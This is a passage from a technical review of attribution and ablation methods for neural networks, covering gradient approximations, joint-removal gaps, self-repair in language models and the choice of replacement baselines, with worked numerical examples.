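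Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. A second experiment used 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts per task to find each measured head's average error, then used that error to correct the head's estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts and only 13% and 18% of the heads measured, respectively.

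On the name task, the same procedure raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and errors on those prompts can differ from errors in general. They suspect that this selection caused the failure and that random sampling would avoid it. They calculate that, where the method helps, it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the extra computation, so it suits projects that use many prompts.

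### How many calls are enough

Both versions of Guided-AP depend on errors being similar, which nobody can know in advance. Liaw and colleagues look for a condition that guarantees good estimates from a few calls to the model.

They give each of the n tokens in a prompt a weight w_i, which is 0 if the token is present and 1 if it is deleted. The model's attention uses these weights as a mask, so values in between are possible. Let φ be the output as a function of the weights. Expanding about the full prompt, where every weight is 0, the effect of deleting token i is

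∂_iφ + ½·∂_i²φ + ⅙·∂_i³φ + …

This is the earlier expansion about the input. It contains only pure terms, and because the step in w_i is +1, their signs do not alternate.

One backward pass gives the first-order term for every token. The second-order terms lie on the diagonal of H. We can estimate them by multiplying H by a list of random signs, multiplying each entry of the result by the sign in the same position, and averaging over draws. In the running example, the signs (1, 1) give 14 and 6, and the signs (1, −1) give 2 and −6. The averages are 8 and 0, exactly the second derivatives of u and v. The interaction is added in one case and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs so that the cancellation also works at higher orders.

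With only a few random directions, the cancellation is imperfect, and the estimates for tokens with strong interactions are noisy. The algorithm therefore estimates the noise for each token and actually deletes the tokens with the noisiest estimates.

The guarantee depends on a property called stability, which limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all Taylor coefficients of order r, pure and mixed. For every positive number B, this quantity must be at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) does not depend on r. The proof uses B = 4, so the quantity must shrink at least as fast as 1/4ʳ. If α(4) also stays fixed as prompts get longer, the number of tokens with noisy estimates stays within a limit that does not depend on prompt length.

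Under this condition, the number of calls needed to estimate all n effects to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε,

regardless of the number of tokens. If that exceeds n, the algorithm simply deletes each token in turn.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor if it can only query the model for outputs, gradients and derivatives of gradients along chosen directions. The proof uses functions of the form wᵀAw, where A is a random table of numbers. The deletion effects are the diagonal entries of A, and each query reveals only A multiplied by a couple of chosen vectors. After too few queries, many diagonal entries remain random, and at least one guess is likely to be far off. A method that examines the model's internal computation could still be faster.

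The constants are large. With the settings in the proof, reaching ε = 1/16 with 99% confidence takes about 19,500 calls, more than deleting each token of a 10,000-token prompt in turn. Each call for a random direction also takes more compute than an ordinary run. Proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary, so the method may need far fewer calls in practice.

In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. The answer appeared only in the seventh passage. They deleted whole passages rather than tokens. The gradient was largest for the seventh passage, so they measured its effect exactly, kept it in the prompt and estimated the effects of the other eleven from eight random directions. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they examined, as stability requires. They call the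 test a proof of concept and note that deleting all twelve passages in turn might have been faster.

Setting the seventh passage aside probably mattered a great deal. In the attention example, each Taylor coefficient is p times the one before, so an attention share p above a quarter breaks the B = 4 condition. At p = 0.9, the first four orders recover only 34% of the true effect. Liaw and colleagues allow for replacing the softmax with a polynomial, which formally satisfies the condition, but α(4) could then be very large. The guarantee is therefore most plausible for the parts of a prompt that the model doesn't rely on heavily.

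### Mutations in a genetic sequence

Geneticists face the same choice with models that read DNA or RNA. The direct method changes one letter at a time and reruns the model. Each position has three possible replacements, so a sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 runs. Each mutation is a removal with another letter as the baseline. Models usually represent each letter by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The gradient estimate of a mutation's effect is therefore the slope for the new letter minus the slope for the old one.

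Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found that efficient approximations of this kind are difficult for their model, which predicts whether an RNA molecule codes for a protein. They developed a version of integrated gradients for particular mutations and report that it correlates strongly with the effects of synonymous mutations, which leave the protein unchanged. Other mutations may be harder to estimate, because changing a single letter can create a signal that ends the protein early, and a model that has learned this rule may change its output abruptly.

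### Where the gradient is good enough

The gradient is most accurate when each feature is a small part of a large sum. Zhang and Wang tested it on about 5,000 features from two layers of GPT-2, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts. The uncorrected estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. Estimates for neurons patched after their activation functions were also close, with median errors of 4–6%.

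The gradient's estimate is more likely to be far off when the change is larger. Patching with zeros instead of values from another prompt raised the median error for GPT-2's heads on the name task from 4.9% to 13.2%, though in Pythia-410M it lowered the error from 13.3% to 9.4%. In GPT-2, the curvature also changed fastest along the path for heads in the first layer, whose output passes through the whole network. There was no such trend in Gemma-2-2B.

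A common compromise is to shortlist features by gradient and then remove those one by one. This exposes features whose effect the gradient overestimates, but it misses any that the gradient underestimates enough to keep off the shortlist. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names, and its true effect of 0.765 was the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have left it out. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

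Anyone who uses a shortlist should therefore also remove a random sample of the features left off it. If the measured effects are close to the estimates, the gradient is probably reliable for the rest. If they are not, it is often feasible to remove every feature individually. For example, removing each attention head of Llama-3.1-8B in turn takes 1,024 forward runs on one prompt.

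## Do single-feature scores predict the removal of several features?

Removing a language model's attention heads one at a time gives an exact score for each head. Researchers then usually want to remove many heads together. They may prune the lowest-scoring half, or remove all but a few high-scoring heads to see whether those few can do the task alone. Both uses assume that the single-head scores predict the effect of removing several heads together.

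### The exact gap

Take any group of features G. The removal score of a feature is the sum of H(S) over all sets S that contain it, so adding up the scores in G counts H(S) once for each member of G in S. Removing the whole group loses H(S) only once. Subtracting the joint loss from the summed scores gives

sum of scores in G − loss from removing G = Σ (|S∩G| − 1)·H(S),

where the sum covers every set S that shares at least one feature with G, and |S∩G| is the number of features they share. In the running example, {u} and {v} have a factor of 0 and {u,v} has a factor of 1, so the gap is H({u,v}) = 3. This matches 10 − 7.

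A joint effect causes a gap only if it involves at least two features of the group. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have removal scores of 1 and 3, and removing both loses 4, the sum of their scores, even though feature 2 interacts with feature 3. Features outside the group can still affect the gap. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the desk and the lamp have a gap of 2 only when the book is present.

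The error from summing single-feature scores tends to grow faster than the number of features removed. Suppose a model has 100 features that each contribute 1 alone, and each pair has a joint effect of −0.005 because the features overlap slightly. Each removal score is then 1 − 99 × 0.005 = 0.505. For 10 features, the scores sum to 5.05 and the actual loss is 5.28, an error of about 4%. For 50 features, the scores sum to 25.25 and the actual loss is 31.38, an error of about 20%, because the group contains 1,225 pairs instead of 45. Interactions too weak to notice in a small test can therefore cause large errors when predicting the effect of pruning half the features.

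*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gap for activation patching, starting from the full input instead of the baseline. Here the joint loss equals the sum of the single losses plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more removed components. For u and v, that term is −3. One extra run gives the joint loss of any one group without computing these terms, but there are too many groups to test them all.

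### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues define a test called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the drop in the model's output when that group is removed. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. Removing one feature at a time satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, but it fails Sensitivity-2 in the running example. Integrated gradients gives scores of 5 and 2 in that example, which satisfy Sensitivity-2 but not Sensitivity-1.

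Their Proposition 4 states that five methods (removal, gradient × input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT Rescale) all pass for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The "if" direction is easy to show for a linear model, because each method gives a feature its coefficient times its value, and removing a group of features reduces the output by the sum of those products.

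For the other direction, suppose that all the methods pass for every n, at every input:

1. Passing for n = 1 means that every score equals the removal score.
2. Passing for larger n means that the loss from any group is the sum of its members' removal scores. The model then has no joint effects, so it is a sum of functions of one feature each.
3. Gradient × input must also equal the removal score at every value of every feature. As shown earlier, this is possible only if each of those functions is a straight line.

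The third step needs gradient × input because removal and integrated gradients also pass for every n on u² + v, which is curved but has no joint effects.

The published proof assumes that a non-linear model must have two features whose separate losses don't add up to their joint loss, which is not always true. Suppose that any one of three features is enough for an output of 1. Removing one or two of them loses nothing, so the losses add up for every pair. Removing all three does lower the output, even though their separate losses sum to 0. The proposition still holds, because such a model fails Sensitivity-3.

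### How the methods did in 2017

Since no method can pass every test, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. They used these models:

- two kinds of network for MNIST's handwritten digits, with four activation functions
- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, on ImageNet photographs
- a shallow network and an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, for film reviews

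For each input and each n from 1 to about 80% of the features, they removed 100 random groups of n features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the actual losses. They averaged these correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset.

In every experiment, removal was best at identifying the few most important features, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew. On the simpler models, the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on larger groups. On the shallow film-review network, all the methods agreed and had almost perfect correlations at nearly every n, because each word contributed to the output roughly independently. That network matched the LSTM's accuracy of 87.3%, so reaching that accuracy on this task did not require the joint effects that a more elaborate model can represent.

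Correlation is a lenient measure here, because scores that were all double the actual loss would still get a perfect 1. The results therefore show how well a method predicts which groups matter more, but give little evidence of whether it predicts the size of the loss.

A second experiment took a handwritten zero that a network with sigmoid units had classified, and deleted pixels in order of their scores. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while removing one pixel at a time did not. Deleting the pixels that single-pixel removal ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Background pixels were −1 and ink was 1, so setting a background pixel to zero turned it grey. One grey pixel inside the zero hardly matters, but a grey patch makes the digit look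 less like a zero.

Ancona and colleagues concluded that the two methods "are solving two different goals", with removal describing each feature in isolation and integrated gradients describing features together.

### How a deletion benchmark picks its winner

The same reversal happens in a model with only three features,

f(u,v,w) = u + v − uv + 0.3w,

where either u or v is enough for the first part of the output. With every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero, the removal scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows the output as each method's top-ranked features disappear.

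| Features deleted | Removal order (w, u, v) | Shapley order (u, v, w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking features by removal score gives the best result after one deletion but not after two. The first result is guaranteed, because the feature with the highest removal score is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the output most. A benchmark that stops early therefore favors removal scores, which are computed in much the same way as the benchmark itself.

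For random deletions, we can work out exactly which scores a benchmark favours. Suppose it removes each feature independently with probability p. Removing feature i destroys the joint effect of a set S only if the other |S| − 1 features are still there, which has probability (1 − p)^(|S|−1). The average effect of removing i is therefore

Σ (1 − p)^(|S|−1)·H(S), over every set S that contains i.

Because the removals are independent, these averages are also the single-feature scores that best predict the output, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. For the study-room model they are:

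| Share of features removed | Book | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 3½ | ½ | ½ |
| Almost all | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all shares | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

The first row contains the removal scores, and the third contains the solo effects. The last row contains the Shapley values, because the average of (1 − p)^(|S|−1) over all p from 0 to 1 is 1/|S|. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value in this model because no feature is raised to a power above one.

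Sensitivity-n removes a fixed number of features, n. For a large input, this is almost the same as removing each feature with probability n divided by the total number of features. The results are consistent with the formula above. Single-feature removal scores count joint effects in full, which is right when n is 1 and increasingly wrong as n grows. The same bias affects tests on masks that remove about half of the input, such as those used for ProxySPEX, where a good single-feature score has to discount joint effects heavily.

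So a deletion benchmark can show which scores suit a particular amount of deletion, but not that one method is more faithful to a model in general. Someone who plans to prune half of a model's heads should test the scores by removing about half of the heads, preferably the ones they would prune based on the scores, since random groups may behave differently.

### Language models that compensate

Testing the removal of several parts together is especially important in language models, because later parts of the model often compensate when an earlier part is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

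For each layer, they compared its direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with how much that logit fell when they removed the layer. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it computes probabilities. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

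Another attention layer, later in the network, often contributed more than before. Some late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that alternate with attention layers, lowered the predicted word's logit less than they normally do. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout might teach networks to cope with losses.

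*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested the removal of single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct word's logit minus the actual drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families had some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

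Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the sum of its components' outputs by a measure of that sum's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining outputs have more influence on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Any two components that affect the size of the sum can also interact through this division, even if neither takes the other's output as input.

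Compensation is the "either suffices" case with heads in place of words. Each head's single score is too low, and the loss from removing the group exceeds the sum of those scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 small on the name task with Mary and John. Three "name mover" heads contribute heavily to writing the correct name. Removing all three lowers the margin between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head alone.

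### Errors in both directions

A uniform correction, such as multiplying every score by 1.9, would not work even for this one task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the task on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing each removed head's value with its value from the second prompt. Earlier research had identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the task's circuit.

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
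|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The first two losses add up to 6.19, far more than the loss from removing all the heads. Removing all the heads does less harm than removing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other heads help the model when the circuit is in place but push towards the wrong name when it is gone, so removing them then raises the margin by 1.08.

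Within the circuit, some heads pass information to others, and both are needed. For all 36 pairs of a "sender" and a "receiver" that the paper tested, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Backup heads show the opposite pattern. The score of one of them, head 2 of layer 10, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone. Head 7 of the same layer normally lowers the margin, but without the name movers it becomes helpful, and its score changes from −1.25 to 0.27. A researcher who removed it because of its first score would lose a head that helps in the pruned model.

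Not all heads labelled as backups behave like that. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had almost no interaction with the name movers in this study. Gong and colleagues used a different replacement value when they scored heads, so the two sets of measurements aren't directly comparable.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure from small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing attention heads with large gradients but small removal effects one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The paper describes this as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but it divides the joint loss by the average single loss when it should divide by the sum of the single losses. The ten sorting networks had 35 such heads in total, an average of 3.5 per network.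 If the joint test removed all of them, the single losses would add up to about 11 points and the true ratio would be about four.

The measure of accuracy also exaggerates joint effects. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right, so several small disturbances can together make an answer wrong even if none would alone. The joint losses ranged from 10 to 73 points across networks, so even the corrected ratio averages very different cases.

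### Finding backups without trying every group

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues avoid testing most pairs by starting from a group of heads that a researcher already considers important. Their method removes each remaining head twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the group is absent. This takes two runs per head on each prompt.

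They prove that the growth in a head's effect contains every interaction between the head and the removed group. When only one feature is removed, the change in the head's effect is the pairwise difference from earlier with its sign reversed. They also prove that some backups cannot be found from single-head data alone. A head can be completely inactive until another head is removed, and in the intact model its activation, gradient and removal score may all match those of a useless head.

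On the name task, the method scored 0.941 at finding the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single removal scored 0.603 and attribution patching 0.650. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the method's score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on knowing the right group in advance. On other head types and tasks, the growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method can therefore suggest candidates for joint removal but can't replace it.

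Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the picture of a backup that switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only removing that signal, they turned it down gradually, with a dose λ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line,

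E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

Here own_r is r's contribution at the neutral dose and γ_r is the slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so the component contributed more as the main signal weakened. Many of these components already opposed the verdict in the intact model, and removing the main signal reduces their opposition, which looks like repair.

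If r's contribution changes linearly with the dose, the slope γ_r also equals the gap between the sum of the single losses and the joint loss. The sum includes r's contribution at the normal dose, own_r + γ_r, while the joint loss includes its contribution at the neutral dose, own_r. This matches the earlier formula only approximately, because the value that replaces r also changes with the dose. A slope estimated from a few partial doses could then predict the effect of a joint removal without running it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the values at two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

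The evidence comes from one task, plus seven heads in GPT-2's name task that also follow the line. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because the words they promote or suppress relate to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. In models with two main neurons, turning both down at low doses changed the later components by more than the sum of the two separate changes, so pairwise slopes miss part of the effect when the removed group is larger.

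*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten "retrieval" heads one by one, the backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that normally suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained. Since reduced suppression can compensate only until there is none left to reduce, the first few removals can make a model look more robust than it is. The backup heads did not respond when researchers cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to them, so the simple account in which one component reads another's output is incomplete, at least in this case.

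### Inputs that overlap

Inputs can make up for one another too. Single scores may add up well for the sentences of one paragraph, as AttriBoT's search assumes, but not where a document repeats a fact. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a model for a new dataset, using 1.62 million published test results for about 47,000 models. Its inputs include each model's name and a written description. Cai and colleagues measured how much recommendation quality fell without each input, and compared this with a Shapley-style average over different combinations of inputs. The name and the description each helped a good deal alone, but added much less when the other was present, since both identify the model. This overlap was visible in the Shapley-style scores but not in the leave-one-out scores.

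These scores describe performance over many datasets, while those in the running example explain one output, but the arithmetic is the same. You can't distinguish overlapping features from features that need each other using Shapley values alone, but you can by comparing them with leave-one-out scores. With two features, a feature's removal score minus its Shapley value is half the joint effect. For u, the difference is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, half of 3. For two overlapping inputs, it is negative. With more features, the difference combines joint effects of different sizes and signs, so a value near zero doesn't rule out overlap.

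## What should replace the removed feature?

Two studies can give the same attention head different scores just because they replace its output with different values. Every score in this comparison except the raw gradient depends on the replacement value. In the running example, replacing u with 0 lowers the output from 7 to 1, so u scores 6. Replacing it with 0.5 lowers the output only to 3, for a score of 4. Replacing it with 1, the value it already has, changes nothing, so u scores 0.

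### Distance from the baseline

If d is the distance between u and its baseline, expanding about the input gives u a removal score of 10d − 4d², which is 6 for d = 1, 4 for d = 0.5 and 0 for d = 0. Every term in this expansion contains a power of x_i − b_i, so a feature already at its baseline scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

In a photograph of a black beetle on white paper, replacing a pixel of the beetle with black hardly changes the image. With a black baseline, the beetle therefore scores close to zero and the paper receives nearly all the attribution. A white baseline reverses this, and a grey baseline gives grey objects scores close to zero. Gradient × input and integrated gradients have the same problem, because both multiply by the distance from the baseline.

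Deng and colleagues favour averaging the scores over several baselines so that no single one dominates. This can give a different score from using the average value as the baseline. If half the baselines for u are 0 and half are 1, u's average score is (6 + 0)/2 = 3, but with a baseline of 0.5 it scores 4. The scores differ because the output is nonlinear in u.

### One baseline value or all of them

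The removal score of u does not depend on b_v, as noted earlier, although its split into solo and joint effects does. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value use inputs in which v has moved towards its baseline, so b_v affects the whole score they give to u. With b_u fixed at 0:

| Baseline value of v | Removal score of u | Integrated gradients score of u | Shapley value of u |
|---|---|---|---|
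| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Single-feature removal has the advantage of needing only one baseline value for each score. Someone who doubts the score of one pixel only has to question one replacement value, rather than 50,176. The advantage shrinks when researchers remove features in groups, because the result then depends on the baseline value of every feature in the group.

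### Zero, averages and blurs

Zero is the simplest replacement because it requires no data. It is a natural choice when zero means absence, as in a word count. But the meaning of zero depends on the input encoding. In the digit classifier with background pixels of −1, zero was grey.

Replacing a feature with its average value measures how much the prediction changes because the input differs from a typical one in that feature. A patient with average blood pressure therefore gets a score of zero for blood pressure, even if the model predicts a low risk partly because the blood pressure isn't high. The average may also be a value that no real input has. If smoking is coded as 0 or 1 and half the patients in a dataset smoke, the average is 0.5, which no patient has.

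For images, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists blurring as another option. Blurring removes a region's detail but keeps its colour and brightness, which suits questions about shape or texture. However, it leaves a patch of clear sky almost unchanged, so the score won't reflect a model's reliance on the colour blue. Inpainting uses a second model to fill the removed region with something plausible, but it may paint back what the researcher wanted to remove, such as a dog's ear.

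### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to replacing a feature with a constant is that it creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. Similarly, if a medical record describes a three-year-old who weighs 15 kilograms, replacing the age with an average of 40 produces a record of a 40-year-old who weighs 15 kilograms. Training did little to determine the model's output for such a person, so a large change in output may reflect how unusual the record is more than how important age is.

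Prediction difference analysis tries to avoid this by averaging over values that the feature might plausibly have had. If c is the class, its probability without feature i is

p(c | x without i) = Σ p(x_i | the other features) · p(c | x with that value of x_i),

where the sum covers all possible values of x_i. The first factor is hard to estimate for an image, because a pixel could depend on thousands of others. The 2008 version of the method therefore ignored the other features and used the overall distribution of x_i. This is called marginal sampling, and it can still put a red pixel in a blue sky.

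Zintgraf and colleagues replaced it in 2017 with conditional sampling. They assumed that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in an image. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a window of 10 by 10 pixels and a larger one of 14 by 14 around it.
2. Draw ten random fillings for the inner window from a normal distribution, given the pixels in the border between the two.
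3. Run the classifier on each filled image and average the probabilities of the class.
4. Subtract the logarithm (base 2) of the new odds from that of the original odds. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the score is 2.
5. Repeat for every position of the window, and give each pixel the average score of all the windows that contain it.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 window positions, so this takes about 462,000 runs. The researchers needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

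In a visual comparison of heat maps, conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more on the object, while marginal sampling also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings, for example in a picture of a saxophone. However, a map that looks sensible to people may not match what the network used.

*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) applies the same idea to video, sampling the replacement from a normal distribution fitted to patches around the hidden region.

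### What plausible values put back

Defenders of constant replacement values reply that a plausible replacement restores the information that removal was meant to take away. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge this effect but consider it desirable, because under conditional sampling a pixel scores highly only if it both matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

Suppose that in the data behind the running example, u equals 1 in 90% of the cases where v equals 1, and 0 in the rest. Conditional sampling then leaves u unchanged nine times out of ten, so u's score drops from 6 to 0.6. The score drops even though the model is the same, because u can usually be predicted from v. Removal also gives low scores when either of two features suffices, but here the overlap is in the data rather than the model.

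An extreme case makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose u and v are equal in every training example, with half of the examples at (1,1) and half at (0,0). Three models compute 2u, 2v and u + v, so they agree on all the data. At the input (1,1), setting one feature at a time to zero gives these scores:

| Model | Score of u with zero | Score of v with zero | Both scores with conditional sampling |
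|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2v | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| u + v | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the removed feature with zero distinguishes the three models, while conditional sampling does not. Defenders of conditional sampling can say that the models differ only on inputs that never occur. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know what information each feature adds, but a poor one for someone checking whether a network relies on a feature that merely correlates with good health in the training data. Features that occur together in training may not do so later.

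Conditional sampling also causes a problem for Shapley values. In the model 2u, the average output is 1, and knowing either feature raises the expected output to 2. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though the model ignores v. Single-feature removal always gives an ignored feature an attribution of 0, because changing that feature never changes the output. If the features are mutually independent, marginal and conditional sampling are the same, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

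A compromise is to keep a region's texture but destroy its structure. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this with networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out. Its replacement preserves the image's local statistics but not the shape of the ventricle, the heart's pumping chamber. Replacing the ventricle in only the two frames that experts had annotated and replacing it throughout the clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used it, presumably because in the first case the other frames still showed it.

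### Replacing words

Text has no obvious equivalent of grey in images. One option is to delete a word and close the gap, but *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deletion can also produce unusual inputs. Many programs therefore insert a filler that keeps the length the same. The paper advises comparing methods only when they use the same replacement.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses as its replacement the padding token, which programs normally add to make a batch of texts equally long. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of padding that a model should ignore but processes by mistake. Even small amounts shifted the internal activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and made the smaller models write worse text. The results show that a padding token is not the same as an absent word, but they do not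 measure errors in attribution, because the researchers added padding to intact prompts.

### Zero and average activations

Inside a network, the simplest replacements are again zero and the average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation.

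If a head's output is close to 5 on every prompt, zeroing it may do great damage because later layers have adapted to that value, while replacing it with its average does almost none. The model depends on the constant, but the head carries hardly any information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large drop in performance after zeroing only as evidence that the model depends on the head when it is removed completely. The paper used zeroing because mean replacement often failed to distinguish between the groups of heads it was comparing.

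*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that reason about images. It divides a region's activations into context, which neighbouring regions share, and evidence for the answer. Zeroing the region removes both, while replacing it with the average of its neighbours keeps most of the context. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance, the average scored 0.669, zero 0.641 and random noise 0.629. The order fits the argument, but the differences are small.

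Some studies report that replacing a feature with zero or with the average gives nearly the same results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task. In five of seven model families, the performance drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. But the average was taken over all units in all layers, and in the five families it was about 0.0001 or less, so using it was bound to resemble using zero. The comparison is therefore little evidence about replacing each unit with its own average.

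*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It replaced weights in Gemma-3-1B with either zero or the overall average, and the two had almost the same effect because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

### Values from other prompts

A third choice is the value that the component takes on another prompt. Resampling picks that prompt at random, while activation patching uses a matched prompt with a different answer. The argument for this approach is that each component only takes values it would actually produce, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task.

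The matched prompt also makes the question more precise. If it differs from the original only in a name, a head that handles grammar has the same output on both prompts and scores zero, as a black pixel does when the baseline is black. This helps find the heads that choose between the names, but it hides everything else the task requires. Mueller and colleagues point out that the second prompt largely defines the task. Swapping in a random name tests whether the model prefers the correct name to a random one, which is easier than choosing between two names in the sentence.

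Realistic values can still form an unrealistic combination. After a swap, one head carries information about "John" while the others still carry information about "Mary", a state the network may never reach on its own. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the feature.

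*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) returns to replacing a component with a constant, but chooses the constant that makes the model's loss as low as possible. It starts from the component's average at each position in the text and adjusts from there. Any remaining increase in loss is then more likely to come from the missing information than from a harmful replacement.

### How much the choice changes the results

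Mueller and colleagues compared three replacement values, using the same gradient-based estimate to score every connection in a model. For a range of reduced model sizes, they kept only the highest-scoring connections and measured how far the reduced model's behaviour was from the original's, where zero is a perfect result.

| Model and task | Average | Optimal constant | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
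| GPT-2, names | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Replacement values from contrasting prompts scored best every time, but the test itself also replaced the discarded connections with values from contrasting prompts. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result partly for that reason. They also tested a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, which gave them an independent right answer. Contrasting prompts had no advantage at identifying that circuit's connections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average scored 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and the contrasting prompt 0.73.

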